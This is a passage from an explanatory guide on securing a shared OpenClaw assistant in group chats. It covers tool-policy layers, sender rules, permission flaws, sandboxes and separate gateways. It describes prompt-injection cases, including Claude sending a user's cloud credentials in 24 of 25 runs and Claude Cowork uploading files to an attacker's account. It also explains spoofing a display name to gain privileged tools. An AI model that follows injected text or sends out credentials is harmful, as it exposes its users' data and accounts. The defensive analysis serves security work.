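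About one adaptive attack in eight still succeeded after the training that Guo and colleagues describe, so the harm from a wrong decision matters. Let *q* be the probability that the model decides wrongly, *L* the harm that results, and *c* the time and annoyance of checking with Ana. Leaving the decision to the model is worthwhile only if *qL* is less than *c*. If *q* is 1%, the mistake must do less harm than a hundred interruptions. A wrong calendar entry easily meets that condition, but posting Ana's bank statement to the club or deleting her files does not, because an apology would not undo either one.

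An attacker can also make a mistake more likely by trying repeatedly. A model may become more suspicious over these attempts, as Ash did, but the attacker may erase that suspicion by opening a new conversation, as Ash's attacker did.

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, conclude that the model should not decide who has permission, what is secret or whose word takes priority. These facts are already fixed when a request arrives, so ordinary software can enforce them. Their system works out each person's permissions before calling the model. It then handles each person in a separate model call without the others' private history, and checks the draft replies for secrets the recipient is not allowed to see. In tests with four models on Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the system kept the secrets under every attack and was also more useful to authorised people than the ordinary setup.

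Fan and colleagues call the resulting boundaries "unbreakable", which is too strong. The final check looks for listed secrets in known forms, so it could miss an unlisted or paraphrased secret. The system also writes a separate reply to each person, whereas Ana's assistant posts one reply that the whole club can read. Most importantly, someone has to specify the permissions in advance, which is much easier for reading the salary database than for cancelling Carla's hall.

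When developers find a flaw in ordinary code, as they repeatedly did in OpenClaw's allowlists, they can fix it, add a test, and expect the same message to get the same answer from then on. Nobody can yet do that for a model's judgment of who is asking. The good results from clear labels also depend on code, because the software has to give the model the right name. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, notes labeled with their owners' names led to misuse in 1 of 390 runs when the prompt also identified the person asking, and in 9 of 95 when it didn't.

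For Ana, a sensible division would let the model interpret requests and act on those she could easily reverse, while code confirms who is asking before anything irreversible happens. In the disputed cases in between, the assistant can often simply ask the person concerned. If Ben says that Carla no longer needs the hall, the assistant can ask Carla instead of deciding whether Ben is trustworthy or senior enough, as long as the gateway can verify that the answer came from Carla's account.

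## Tool permissions set by room and by sender

Ben may want to ask the assistant when the club next meets, and answering him doesn't require a shell. Ana can let him ask and still limit what the assistant does for him by setting a tool policy, a set of rules about which tools the model may use in a given turn. As OpenClaw's *Tool policy* describes, ordinary code applies the rules by filtering out blocked tools before it sends the request to the model provider, so the model can't call a blocked shell even if Leo has completely fooled it.

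In idealised form, the available tools *T* are an intersection of sets:

*T* = *G* ∩ *A* ∩ *P*(room, sender)

*G* is the set of tools that the gateway's global policy permits. *A* is the set that the agent's own policy permits, since one gateway can run several agents. *P* is the set permitted for this sender in this room. If the tools run in a sandbox, a further policy permits a set *S*, and the model gets only *T* ∩ *S*. Suppose the global policy permits web search, the shell and messaging, the agent's policy permits web search and the shell, and the club's room permits web search and messaging. The model gets only web search, because no other tool is in all three sets. Once any layer removes a tool, no other layer can restore it.

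OpenClaw has more layers than this, including named starting lists called profiles and limits for particular model providers. It also has an "elevated" mode that runs shell commands outside the sandbox, so an owner who turns it on weakens the last step.

### What the lists control

Each layer can have an allow list, a deny list or both, and a tool on both lists is blocked. An allow list with any entries blocks every tool not on it, but an empty one blocks nothing. This is easy to get wrong because an empty list of permitted group senders in OpenClaw blocks everybody. An owner who wants a room to have no tools must therefore deny them all, which they can do with the wildcard "*".

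A third kind of entry, "alsoAllow", adds tools to those the layer already permits. If the layer has no allow list, OpenClaw treats the layer as permitting every tool. An owner who lists only the shell under "alsoAllow" could easily think they were making a small exception, when the layer actually permits every tool.

The lists match tools by name, and different tools can do the same job. Denying "write" leaves "apply_patch", a separate tool that also edits files, even though allowing "write" enables both. OpenClaw advises owners who want to block all file changes to deny the whole group of file tools. Even that achieves little if the shell is still allowed, because a shell command can read or change any file the assistant's process can.

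Tool names also change. OpenClaw renamed its tool for inspecting images from "image" to "view_image", and the project provides a command to repair old lists. If an owner's allow list still had the old name, the tool would disappear and somebody would soon complain, but if the old name were in the deny list, the tool would presumably become available again without anyone noticing.

### Askers, commanders and owners

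OpenClaw distinguishes between who can make requests of the assistant, who can use slash commands, and who is the owner. By default, the allowlists and pairing approvals that decide who can make requests also decide who can use slash commands, but an owner can set a separate list for commands. Another setting lists the accounts that count as the owner.

Ana should fill in that last list. According to OpenClaw, only owners can use the command that switches a room between answering mentions and answering everything, but a sender can qualify by being on either the owner list or the platform's ordinary private allowlist. If Ana had added Ben's number to that allowlist so he could message the assistant privately, he might count as an owner too.

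Some tools are available only when the owner is asking. They include "gateway", which inspects and changes the assistant's own configuration; "cron", which schedules jobs that continue after the conversation ends; and a tool for logging in to WhatsApp. These restrictions are useful in a group because they apply even if the room's policy doesn't mention the tools. They work only if every route to a tool checks that the sender is the owner, and for a while some of OpenClaw's routes didn't make that check.

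GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's owner-only gateway tool access checks were incomplete* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.17. A person the owner had approved to send private messages could use a particular tool call to reach configuration actions meant for the owner. The program compared tool names in several places, and some routes used broader permissions than the action needed. The developers fixed the flaw by marking three tools as owner-only in their definitions and moving the check into shared code. The damage was limited because exploiting the flaw required an approved sender and didn't by itself let that person run code.

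A second flaw lasted longer. OpenClaw documents /send, which turns the assistant's replies in a conversation on or off, as an owner-only command. But GitHub Advisory Database's *Non-owner command-authorized sender can change the owner-only /send session delivery policy* (2026) reports that the code checked only whether the sender could give commands. The program correctly determined whether the sender was the owner, but the /send handler didn't use the result. Ben could have silenced the assistant in the club's group until somebody turned it back on. The flaw was present from at least mid-January until version 2026.3.24, even though the project had already fixed the same kind of mistake in two other commands.

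### The documented Telegram example

For a message in a group, OpenClaw looks for a tool rule in four places and uses the most specific:

1. a rule for this sender in this room
2. the room's general rule
3. a default rule for this sender, for use in any room
4. the default rule for all rooms

OpenClaw illustrates the order with a Telegram configuration. Suppose the club has moved to Telegram, the room in the example is the club's, and the one sender it names is Ana, whose account number is 123456789. The configuration then contains three rules:

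- By default, deny the shell.
- In the club's room, deny the shell and the tools for reading and writing files.
- In the club's room, for Ana, also allow the shell.

The table shows what the rules do if the global and agent policies permit everything and the access settings let the sender's message through. With OpenClaw's default settings, the gateway would drop a message from Leo before any tool rule applied.

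| Who asks, and where | Rule that applies | Shell | Reading and writing files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, in the club's room | The club's room rule | No | No |
| Ana, in the club's room | Ana's rule for that room | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone, in a room without an entry | The default room rule | No | Yes |
| Ana, in private | None of the three | Yes | Yes |

Leo keeps every tool that the room rule doesn't name. Depending on the setup, these could include the browser, apply_patch and the tools for reading other sessions. The example explains the order, but it isn't a safe one to copy for protecting a room with strangers in it.

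The "*" entry in the third row sets the default rule and also lets the assistant work in every room. If Ana joins a new group and makes no entry for it, permitted members there can have the assistant read and write files, which they couldn't do in the club. She would be safer with a strict default and looser rules for rooms she has thought about. If she removed the "*" entry, the gateway would ignore unlisted rooms.

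Ana's exception doesn't apply in other rooms because it is part of the club's entry. In an unlisted room, she loses shell access like everyone else.

### Whether a sender rule adds to the room rule or replaces it

The table has Ana reading and writing files in the club, although her rule mentions only the shell. The example gives a reason to doubt that the program combines the two rules and leaves the file tools blocked, as an owner might expect. OpenClaw's documentation repeats that "deny wins", but if that applied between a sender rule and a room rule, the room's ban on the shell would make Ana's exception useless.

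These rules were introduced in a late January 2026 change titled *Add per-sender group tool policies and fix precedence*. In that version, a function checks the four places in order and returns the first rule it finds, without reading the rest. Ana's rule has no deny list, and "also allow the shell" without an allow list permits everything, so she has every tool at this layer.

Two of the developers' tests show the same behavior. In one, the default rule for all rooms permits only reading, a default rule for "alice" permits reading and the shell, and the test requires that Alice has the shell while Bob doesn't. If the program had intersected the rules, Alice wouldn't have had the shell either. In the other, a default rule gives "admin" the shell, but one room has its own rule permitting only reading, and the test requires that the admin not get the shell there. So only an exception written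 for that room, not a general exception for a trusted person, overrides the room's own rule.

Version 2026.6.9, from the summer, still has a function that returns a single policy, and the current documentation has the same order and example. This is consistent with replacement still happening, although the function's outline can't prove how it works internally.

"Deny wins" therefore applies within one rule and between layers. If the global policy denies the shell, Ana's exception in the club can't restore it. But between the room's rule and the sender's, the more specific one replaces the other, regardless of what either denies. In the formula, *P* is one rule chosen from four, and the intersection happens only after that choice.

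The difference hardly matters for Ana, because anyone with a shell can read files anyway, but it matters a great deal if she uses a sender rule to restrict someone. Suppose the club's room denies the shell and all file tools, and Ana adds a rule for Leo that denies only the browser. On the January code, that rule replaces the room's rule, and Leo gains the shell and the file tools. To restrict him further, she would have to repeat all the room's bans in his rule.

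A room's rule likewise replaces the default rule, which is why the documented example denies the shell twice. In the January code, though, Slack apparently didn't apply the default rule to a channel that the owner had listed without a tool rule. An owner who listed a channel just to permit it might therefore have removed its only tool restriction.

In May, OpenClaw (2026) extended sender rules beyond rooms to the global and agent policies, so that owners could also restrict a person's tools in private chats. An agent's rule for a sender overrides the global rule for that sender, even if the agent's rule is empty, so a blank entry can cancel a restriction.

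### A sender rule needs the right sender

Until late February, someone else could also gain Ana's exception by changing a name. The owner keyed each sender rule to an ID, phone number, username or display name, and the program compared that key with all four of the sender's details. GitLab's *OpenClaw's typed sender-key matching for toolsBySender prevents identity-collision policy bypass* (2026) reports that a sender could match a privileged rule through a name that can be changed.

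In the January code, using a permanent number as the key gave no protection. If Ana's rule had the key 123456789, the program compared it with the sender's ID and, if that failed, with the sender's phone number, username and display name. Leo could have matched the rule by changing his display name to Ana's account number, and the change would have looked only a little odd to the rest of the club.

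Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25498* (2026) lists the flaw in versions up to 2026.2.21-2. The fix requires each key to have a type prefix, such as "id:" or "name:", and treats old keys without one as IDs. Owners can still write a rule for a display name. This is wise only if the rule removes tools, and even then the person can escape it by changing their name.

### Ana's tools and Leo's instructions

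Suppose every rule matches correctly. Ana sees nothing suspicious in Leo's message about the treasurer, so she quotes it and asks the assistant to deal with it. The gateway identifies her as the requester and gives the model her tools and, by default, Leo's message. If Leo had asked directly, the model would have had no shell or file tools, but in Ana's turn it has both, along with his instructions.

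OpenClaw acknowledges this limit. It describes sender rules as a restriction on the current turn's "originating requester", to use as a defence on top of access control. The sender's identity must come from the platform's adapter, so Leo can't get Ana's tools by writing that he is Ana. But the rule doesn't authenticate anything else in the model's input, which may include the words of all twelve people. OpenClaw's *Security* lists this subject as "Requester-scoped controls and prompt context".

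Let *C* be the set of people whose text is in the model's input, and let *P*(*a*) be the tools that person *a* may use in the room. The gateway permits every tool in *P*(requester), but to be safe whichever text the model follows, it would have to permit only the tools that are in *P*(*a*) for every *a* in *C*. When Ana quotes Leo, this rule excludes the shell. Enforcing it automatically would require provenance controls that reliably record who wrote each piece of text.

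Ana can get most of the benefit from a much simpler rule that gives everyone in the room, including her, the same tools. Then it doesn't matter which member's instructions the model follows, because no member has tools that the others lack. Text from outside the room is still a problem, because the author of a web page shouldn't be able to use any tools.

An exception for the owner gives the model the most power in a room where strangers can write part of its input. Ana has the same power in her private chat, where less of the text comes from strangers. If she needs the shell while talking to the club, she can run the command in her private chat and paste the result into the group. This takes perhaps a minute and lets her read the result before the others do.

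Stricter context settings only partly close the gap. Ana could set the gateway to leave out quotes and history from people who aren't allowed to make requests. But if Ben is allowed to, his earlier requests stay in the session that the whole room shares, so they are in the model's input again when Ana makes a request.

New messages normally join a run already under way, and the tool rule follows the person who started the turn. If Ben sends a message while the assistant is working for Ana, it would probably reach a model that still has her tools. OpenClaw's documentation doesn't describe this case directly, so an owner who keeps sender exceptions should test it with a harmless request.

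Owner-only tools have the same weakness, which GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) treats as a serious flaw. The "gateway" tool had a guard to stop the model from changing sensitive settings, even in a turn the owner had started. According to the advisory, the guard was a list of forbidden settings that developers maintained by hand, and it fell behind as the program gained new settings. A model influenced by injected text could then have changed how commands ran or where credentials went, and the changes would have survived a restart.

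The project rated the flaw high severity, even though only the owner could use the tool, because its security model treats the AI model as untrusted. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones, covering some prompt and model settings and the mention rules. This is a better design because it blocks any setting nobody has considered. It also shows that the check belongs on the action itself when the requester is genuine but the instructions may not be.

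### Two stricter designs

Moltis, another framework for running personal agents, avoids much of this trouble by starting with no tools allowed. According to its *Tool Policy*, the program sets an upper limit on tool access before it reads any of the owner's tool rules. By default, guests, shared rooms and conversations whose type it can't determine get no tools. The limit also applies to the operator (Moltis' word for the owner), so Ana would have no tools in the club's group, only in a chat that the program had established was private.

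Moltis also combines its layers differently. Each layer's deny list adds to those before it, while a non-empty allow list replaces the previous one. In an example from its documentation, one rule denies the shell and the browser in Telegram private chats, and a later rule allows one sender everything, but that sender still can't use either tool. OpenClaw's Telegram example therefore wouldn't work in Moltis, and the mistake with Leo's browser wouldn't happen.

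An owner can make an exception for one sender in Moltis by leaving the shell off both deny lists, giving the room a short allow list, and giving that sender a longer one. This is more awkward than OpenClaw's method, but the awkward part is granting extra permissions, and a forgotten line is more likely to leave someone with too little access than too much.

In Moltis, an owner who wants any tools in a group must raise the tool limit for the whole messaging account, which also affects private messages from guests and every other shared room on that account. The owner can write rules for each type of chat to restrict those rooms, but if they set up the account through the web interface, Moltis stores the rules in its database and currently ignores them when it determines which tools to permit. Moltis therefore advises owners to set a restrictive global or provider policy first.

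Claude Tag gives everyone who asks in a Slack channel the same access, so a colleague who quotes someone else's message there doesn't give it any extra access. This suits workplaces where a channel's members do the same job, but works less well if one person should be able to approve payments and the others should only see them.

### The cost of strict rules

Club members can't use any tool that Ana removes from their room. The assistant can't find the minutes of the last meeting without file access, or answer Ben's question about the next one without a calendar. If it can only search the web, members may reasonably ask why it is in the group, and Ana will be tempted to turn the other tools back on.

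Asking Ana before each action has a drawback too. In earlier research cited by Michael and Roesner (2026) in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, people faced with many prompts granted more than they should have. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents mostly relied on either frequent prompts or automatic review by another AI model. Users could not see how the automatic review worked and had little control over it. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission setting covered, and users could not turn this off. Its agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser.

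None of the 21 systems fully combined little work for the user, precisely defined policies and consistent enforcement. OpenClaw's room rules are enforced consistently but demand a lot from the user. Ana has to know the names of the tools, the order of four kinds of rule and the difference between "allow" and "alsoAllow". Mistakes also tend to produce no warning. Ben will tell her that the assistant has stopped working if she blocks too much, but Leo may be the first to discover that she blocked too little.

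The survey also suggests that research has given little attention to groups. Michael and Roesner sort the systems by adversary: outside data, third-party tools, the company providing the agent, or an agent that makes mistakes. Their list has no category for someone like Ben, another person who is allowed to make some requests but not others.

### What a mixed group can keep

For a group that includes people the owner doesn't know, the safest useful policy is a short allow list for the room, with no exceptions that give particular senders more tools. An allow list blocks tools that an update or plugin adds later. The table gives a reasonable starting point.

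| Tool | In a mixed group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | Keep | The gateway posts the model's final text itself, so these need no tool |
| Web search | Usually keep | Results may contain injected text, but there is little for it to exploit if the tools below are gone |
| Reading the club's own calendar or documents | Keep, through an account or folder that contains nothing else | The members may see this information anyway |
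| Polls, files and reminders in the same room | Keep if the tool can post only there | A misuse is visible and easy to undo |
| Messages to other people or rooms | Remove | A member could write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name |
| Shell, file tools, logged-in browser | Remove | They can reach almost everything the owner can |
| Reading or messaging other sessions | Remove | They can expose or influence the owner's private chat |
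| Scheduling, configuration, starting other agents | Remove | Their effects can outlast the request |

The messaging row is easy to overlook, but by default an OpenClaw agent with this tool can send messages to other conversations and even to other platforms. A request in the club's Telegram group could therefore produce a message to Ana's employer on Slack. An owner can limit the tool to the current conversation, and since May has been able to do so for one agent without changing the others. For agents that handle untrusted content, OpenClaw recommends denying the tools that change the configuration, schedule jobs, start other agents or send messages into other sessions.

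The calendar row depends on more than the tool policy. OpenClaw can permit the tool that reads a connected calendar and deny the one that edits it, because they have different names. But the policy doesn't restrict which calendar the tool reads. If the connected account holds both the club's calendar and Ana's medical appointments, permission to read covers both. She needs a separate account with only the club's events, or a connection that can reach only the club's calendar.

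A group whose members trust each other can keep more tools. If Ana shares a room only with her partner, and both are allowed to see the household accounts, a tool that reads those accounts makes sense there. The shell is harder to justify, because it would also give her partner access to Ana's work files, and either of them might forward a message from someone else.

Ana should also check that the rules do what she intended. She can inspect and test the tool policy with an OpenClaw command. She can also ask Ben to request something harmless that the club's room shouldn't permit, such as a list of files in an empty folder. She should repeat the test after adding a rule for a single person, because in the January code that kind of rule is the change most likely to restore tools she thought she had removed.

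## Sandboxes, separate agents and separate machines

The club may want its assistant to do a job that needs a shell, such as shrinking forty photos for the newsletter. Ana removed the shell from the club's room because shell commands can reach almost everything on her laptop. She could restore the shell if its commands ran somewhere else.

Four arrangements separate the club from her own affairs to different degrees:

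- One agent does everything directly on her laptop.
- One agent works on the laptop in private chats, but uses containers for groups. A container is an isolated environment with its own files and processes.
- Two agents, one for Ana and one for the club, share a gateway.
- Two gateways have separate credentials and run under separate operating-system users or on separate machines.

OpenClaw runs everything on the host unless the owner turns on sandboxing. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* lists "off" as the default, and TechSpot reported that version 2.0, from August 2026, hadn't changed this. If an owner writes container settings but leaves the sandbox off, the settings have no effect. OpenClaw's security audit checks for this mistake.

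### How "non-main" mode sorts conversations

An owner can turn the sandbox on for every session or choose a mode called "non-main". In that mode, tools run on the host for the agent's main session and in a container for all its other sessions. The gateway checks the session's key to determine which applies. If Ana's agent is called "main", the key of its main session is "agent:main:main". Every room's key, including the club's, instead contains the platform's name, the word "group" and the group's ID, so a room's tools always run in a container.

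The sender doesn't affect where a command runs, which solves a problem that sender rules leave open. If Ana quotes Leo's message in the club chat and the model follows it, the shell command runs in the club's container even though Ana made the request.

Under the same rule, Ben's requests in the club run in a container. But if Ana has also approved him for private messages, his private requests run on her laptop, because they go into the shared main session by default. If Ana gave each private sender a separate session, Ben's private requests would run in a container too. The requests she sends from her own phone presumably would as well, because her chat would no longer use the main session's key. The mode works best when only the owner can message the assistant privately.

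Other settings determine how much the container hides. For this arrangement, OpenClaw suggests one container per session, no workspace access and, if the group needs files, a single shared folder.

The default is one container per agent, not one per session. The club and a group of Ana's neighbours would therefore share a container, and a command from one group could read files left by the other.

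The workspace is the folder where an agent keeps its working files and memory. OpenClaw's *Workspace access* explains that when access is set to "none", tools can't see that folder and get a private one they can read and write. Photos that members attach to messages also go into the private folder.

Ana can then mount one folder from her laptop, which makes it appear inside the container. If she mounts it read-only, the assistant can read the original photos and save smaller copies in its private folder, but can't damage the originals. The assistant gets access to everything in the folder, including anything Ana later puts there by mistake. OpenClaw now requires an extra setting, whose name begins with "dangerouslyAllow", to mount a folder from outside the agent's workspace. The published example for groups lacks this setting, so it may not work as written in current versions.

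According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, a container has no network access by default. It also doesn't inherit the host's environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys.

An administrator can exempt a single chat from the sandbox, and the exemption survives restarts and resets. Someone who exempts the club's session to fix a problem could easily forget to remove the exemption afterward. OpenClaw has a command that shows which sandbox settings are in effect, and Ana would be wise to run it after any such repair.

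### What a malicious file command could reach

Suppose Ana has allowed the shell in the club's room, and Leo gets an instruction past her other checks. The model then runs a command that searches every file it can open for bank details and deletes what it finds. The table shows what the command could reach if the containers work as intended and use the settings described above.

| Arrangement | Files it could read | Files it could change or delete |
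|---|---|---|
| One agent, no sandbox | Everything Ana's user account can open | Nearly all of the same files |
| One agent, groups in containers | The club's private sandbox folder and the shared folder | The private sandbox folder only |
| A second agent on the same gateway, no sandbox | Everything Ana's user account can open | Nearly all of the same files |
| A second agent on the same gateway, in a container | The club's private sandbox folder and any folder Ana mounts for it | The private sandbox folder only |
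| A second gateway under its own user account, no sandbox | That account's files, and anything on the laptop that is open to all users | That account's files |
| A second gateway on its own machine, no sandbox | The files on that machine that the gateway's account can open | Most of the same files, but nothing on Ana's laptop |

On an unprotected laptop, those files include OpenClaw's own data as well as Ana's documents. OpenClaw keeps its configuration, its WhatsApp login, the lists of approved senders, the credentials for the model provider and the transcripts of all sessions in one folder in her home directory. It treats anyone who can modify that folder as a trusted operator. An unsandboxed shell lets Leo modify it, so he could add himself to Ana's allowlist.

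A second agent gives the club its own workspace, memory and instructions. This keeps Ana's notes out of the club's ordinary conversations, and OpenClaw recommends this setup for owners whose personal and public material must never mix. But an unsandboxed shell can reach files outside its agent's workspace. Both agents' commands run under Ana's user account, so the operating system lets either agent open her documents. A second agent without a container therefore protects her files less than a single agent that uses containers for groups.

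A second gateway has the same weakness if it runs under the same user account. Trilogy AI's *The Need For a Multi-Gateway OpenClaw Setup* describes a deployment split into several gateways and calls them "completely isolated processes". Its personal and work launchers read separate Telegram tokens from a keychain. But if the launchers share a user account, as the shared keychain suggests, a shell in one gateway could still read the other's files.

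The club's gateway also needs its own messaging account, either a second WhatsApp number or a bot on another platform. If Ana linked it to her own number, the gateway's files would include a login to her private chats, even if it ran on a different machine. She should also keep the sandbox on, since a command that gets outside it can still steal the credentials stored on the club's machine.

Such limits matter even when the model resists most attacks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded a colleague to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic's model-level defences check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants,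 and here the user had supplied the instructions. A container without the credentials or without a network connection would have stopped all 24. Ana could make the same mistake by pasting in a message from Leo.

### What a container leaves open

A container limits where commands run, but the assistant's reply still goes to the group. If the shared folder contains the members' home addresses, the assistant can list them if asked, without running any command outside the container. It can also post an insult or a false announcement in Ana's name without using any files.

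Some tools act outside the container. The gateway runs on the host, as do any shell commands the owner allows in "elevated" mode. Another setting lets a sandboxed session control the host's browser, where Ana may be logged in to her bank. OpenClaw's stricter example for public groups denies the shell and file tools and allows the messaging and session tools. The denied tools are the ones a container would confine, while messages still go out through the gateway. In that example, the tool policy provides most of the protection and the container is a backup.

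Owners also put keys into containers. An add-on that looks up train times may need one, and because the container doesn't inherit keys from the host, the owner has to supply it. Any command in the container can then use that key. Installing software requires a network connection, a writable file system and administrator rights inside the container, so a club that wants its assistant to do more will push Ana to undo the defaults that protect her.

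Eykholt and colleagues found the results of such choices in both commercial products they tested in 2025. In the GitHub assistant, they connected from the container to a server outside the company and found that the container could reach internal cloud storage with copies of other repositories. The other product let customers build agents that ran Python code. Its container placed no limits on outgoing connections, held certificates and the addresses of internal services, and kept files from earlier sessions, so one user could have found another's data. OpenClaw's suggested settings address each of these faults, but a container alone provides little protection.

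Even a narrow network permission can let files leak. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, ran in a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's own servers, since the product can't work without them. Outside researchers put hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account in a file in the user's workspace. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic then added a check that accepts only the session's own credentials. If Ana let the club's container contact a file-sharing service to fetch the minutes, a command could likewise upload files to someone else's account there.

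The container can also fail. Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 advisories, of which 39 (8.3%) concerned the container boundary. They rated two of these as critical and 14 as high. They argue that OpenClaw never enforced isolation itself, so the strength of the isolation depended on how the owner had configured the container software. The count includes reports of any severity up to mid-April, whether or not developers have fixed them, so it doesn't measure how likely a command is to escape today. The copy of *Sandboxing* that ships with OpenClaw describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary" but a real limit on what a model can reach when it makes a mistake.

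Anthropic's experience suggests that failures are more likely in custom code than in established isolation software. It reports that the isolation software in its products has been dependable, while the network filter it wrote itself failed. In OpenClaw, too, much of the risk is in the code and settings around the container. These include the gateway's network interface, which a sandbox for the club's tools would not cover.

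### One gateway, one trust boundary

OpenClaw uses separate gateways for people who might attack one another. A gateway can serve one person or a team whose members trust one another. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* states that a sandbox can reduce the harm from untrusted text but doesn't make a shared gateway safe for tenants (separate customers or organisations) who don't trust each other.

The gateway isn't designed to keep its users' permissions separate. Anyone logged in as an operator is trusted across the whole gateway, and OpenClaw describes its named operator roles as guardrails for people who work together. Session keys don't separate users either, because they only select a conversation history. They follow a fixed pattern, and anyone who has read the documentation can guess the one for Ana's main session, so a key can't serve as a password.

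Version 2.0 added shared sessions, whose owner decides whether another person may read, suggest changes or take part. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, the developers said that these controls were not a security boundary either, and that access can briefly seem to remain after the owner withdraws it.

OpenClaw's guide to groups says that using a single agent for private chats and "public" groups "works well" if the groups use a sandbox, but its trust model doesn't support letting three strangers instruct a tool-enabled agent on Ana's gateway. The two statements are consistent if the sandbox is meant to limit accidents and occasional mischief, but not if Ana expects it to stop a determined attacker. The project would presumably fix a flaw that let Leo's command out of the container, but it closes reports that merely assume hostile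 people on one gateway.

A company team can share an assistant under this rule. If five bookkeepers share one in Slack, and each is already allowed to see every invoice it can open, being able to instruct it gives none of them new access. OpenClaw accepts this kind of business-only team assistant. Its dedicated machine can be a virtual machine or a container, but the assistant needs its own operating-system user and browser profile, and nobody should sign it in to a personal account or password manager.

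The last condition is probably the easiest to break. If one bookkeeper logs in to a personal Google account to fetch a document and stays logged in, the other four can ask the assistant to read that person's email. The boundary may also stop suiting the team if a temporary worker joins the channel, or if the manager connects the payroll system, which the others have no right to see. A customer's email can still carry hidden instructions, and although the dedicated machine keeps everyone's personal data out of reach, the company's invoices remain exposed.

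OpenClaw offers an experimental tool for people who don't trust one another. It runs a complete gateway for each tenant in a hardened container called a cell. Each cell has its own credentials, stored data and messaging accounts, and a separate internal network stops one cell from contacting another directly. Cells can still reach the internet, so a hijacked cell can send out whatever it holds.

OpenClaw considers the basic cell suitable for tenants who trust whoever runs the host. For riskier work it suggests stronger isolation, such as small virtual machines, and for hostile tenants it suggests separate virtual machines or physical computers with separate administrators. Ordinary containers share the host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in it can affect every container on the host, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel.

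None of this protects tenants from the host's administrator, who can read their files and tokens. Running a separate gateway for the club on her laptop would protect Ana from the members, but they would still have to trust her with everything they write.

### A framework that starts with containers

NanoClaw, another open-source framework that connects an AI agent to chat platforms, uses isolation by default. An earlier version of its documentation described groups as the "fundamental isolation boundary", each with its own files, memory and session. In the current version, every active session runs in its own container, and the owner can't turn off the basic protections for any group. The agent doesn't have access to the owner's home directory, and it can read but not change its own configuration.

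NanoClaw also keeps keys out of the container. A vault on the host stores them and adds them to outgoing web requests. A hijacked agent that searches its files finds only a placeholder. It can still use the accounts its owner has granted it, but it can't copy the keys for use elsewhere. If the vault isn't available, NanoClaw doesn't start the agent.

But separate containers can still share files. NanoClaw organises conversations into "agent groups", and all sessions in a group share a writable folder and can retrieve one another's transcripts. If Ana put her private chat and the club in the same agent group, a club member could reach her notes through the shared folder, despite the separate containers. NanoClaw calls the agent group "the honest unit of blast radius", meaning that an owner should expect a successful attack to reach everything in it. NanoClaw's *Isolation levels* describes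 four degrees of sharing, from separate agent groups to one conversation across several platforms, and the owner picks one each time they connect a chat.

NanoClaw's default limits on network access are looser than OpenClaw's. OpenClaw's containers hold only the tools and have no network connection unless the owner adds one. NanoClaw runs the whole agent in the container, and by default the agent can connect to the internet without going through the vault. An owner can block this, but some tools then stop working. According to the NanoClaw project, an agent that has been attacked can still post the attacker's words in any chat it serves, destroy the files in its workspace, and spend money through the accounts it is allowed to use, and the only protection is for owners to give each agent access to less.

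### One assistant or several

The best argument for a single assistant is that it is useful because it has the owner's information in one place. It can continue a task when Ana moves from her phone to her laptop, and it can check her calendar if the club asks when she could host a meeting. Each split into separate assistants removes a connection that might have been useful, and the owner has to pass information between them herself.

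Running several assistants safely also takes more work than running one. Trilogy AI found that each OpenClaw gateway used three network ports, that gateways with neighbouring port numbers collided, and that copying an old configuration could crash the new gateway. Each gateway also needs its own updates, allowlists and tool rules, and one that is well maintained may be safer than two that are neglected. UNU, the United Nations University, reports that 135,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed to the internet in early 2026, and an owner who forgets about a second gateway could easily leave it exposed too.

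Isolation causes problems even for a large company. When Anthropic ran all of Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that calls the model outside and left only the code execution inside. Corporate security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so they can't watch the agent as it works and can only collect logs afterwards.

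The reason to split the assistant is that every other protection can fail because of a single mistake. An owner may misread a tool rule, an adapter may let the wrong person through, or someone may trick the model with a lie. If the club's assistant runs where Ana's documents don't exist, none of these mistakes can expose them, and she doesn't need to predict the attack. UNU similarly argues that OpenClaw's single-user design is right for a personal assistant on one's own machine but becomes a security failure when a whole organisation shares it.

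A hosted service can handle some of the separation. According to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), an administrator can limit Claude Tag's shared credentials to one private channel, so a company can keep the finance team's accounts away from everyone else without running a second server. But the company has to trust Anthropic to keep the channels apart, and it loses this separation if an administrator attaches the credentials to the whole workspace.

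Convenience is a good reason for Ana to use one assistant for all her own conversations, since separating her phone from her laptop would annoy her every day without protecting her from anyone. It is a much weaker reason to share that assistant with the club, because a separate club assistant would leave her private one unchanged. She would lose only the club's access to her files and calendar, which she should want to remove anyway with three strangers in the group. If the members ask whether she is free on Thursday, she can check and tell them.

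How much separation Ana needs depends on who is in the group and what the group needs. If the strangers left and the rest only wanted their photos shrunk, one agent with a container for the club and a read-only folder would be a reasonable compromise. While the strangers can instruct the assistant, it is worth the trouble to set up a second gateway with its own messaging account, its own operating-system user and the sandbox turned on. A cheap spare computer would be better still, if Ana remembers to update it.

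## Keeping private information out of group replies

Ben is on the club's committee and may see the members' address list. He mentions the assistant in the group and asks for Carla's address so he can return her folding chairs. The gateway allows his request, and the assistant replies with the correct address from the list. The three strangers in the group now have Carla's address too.

Ben was entitled to the answer, but some of the people who read it were not, so private information leaked without any attack. An allowlist of senders doesn't prevent this, because Leo can read every reply in the group even though the gateway would ignore his requests.

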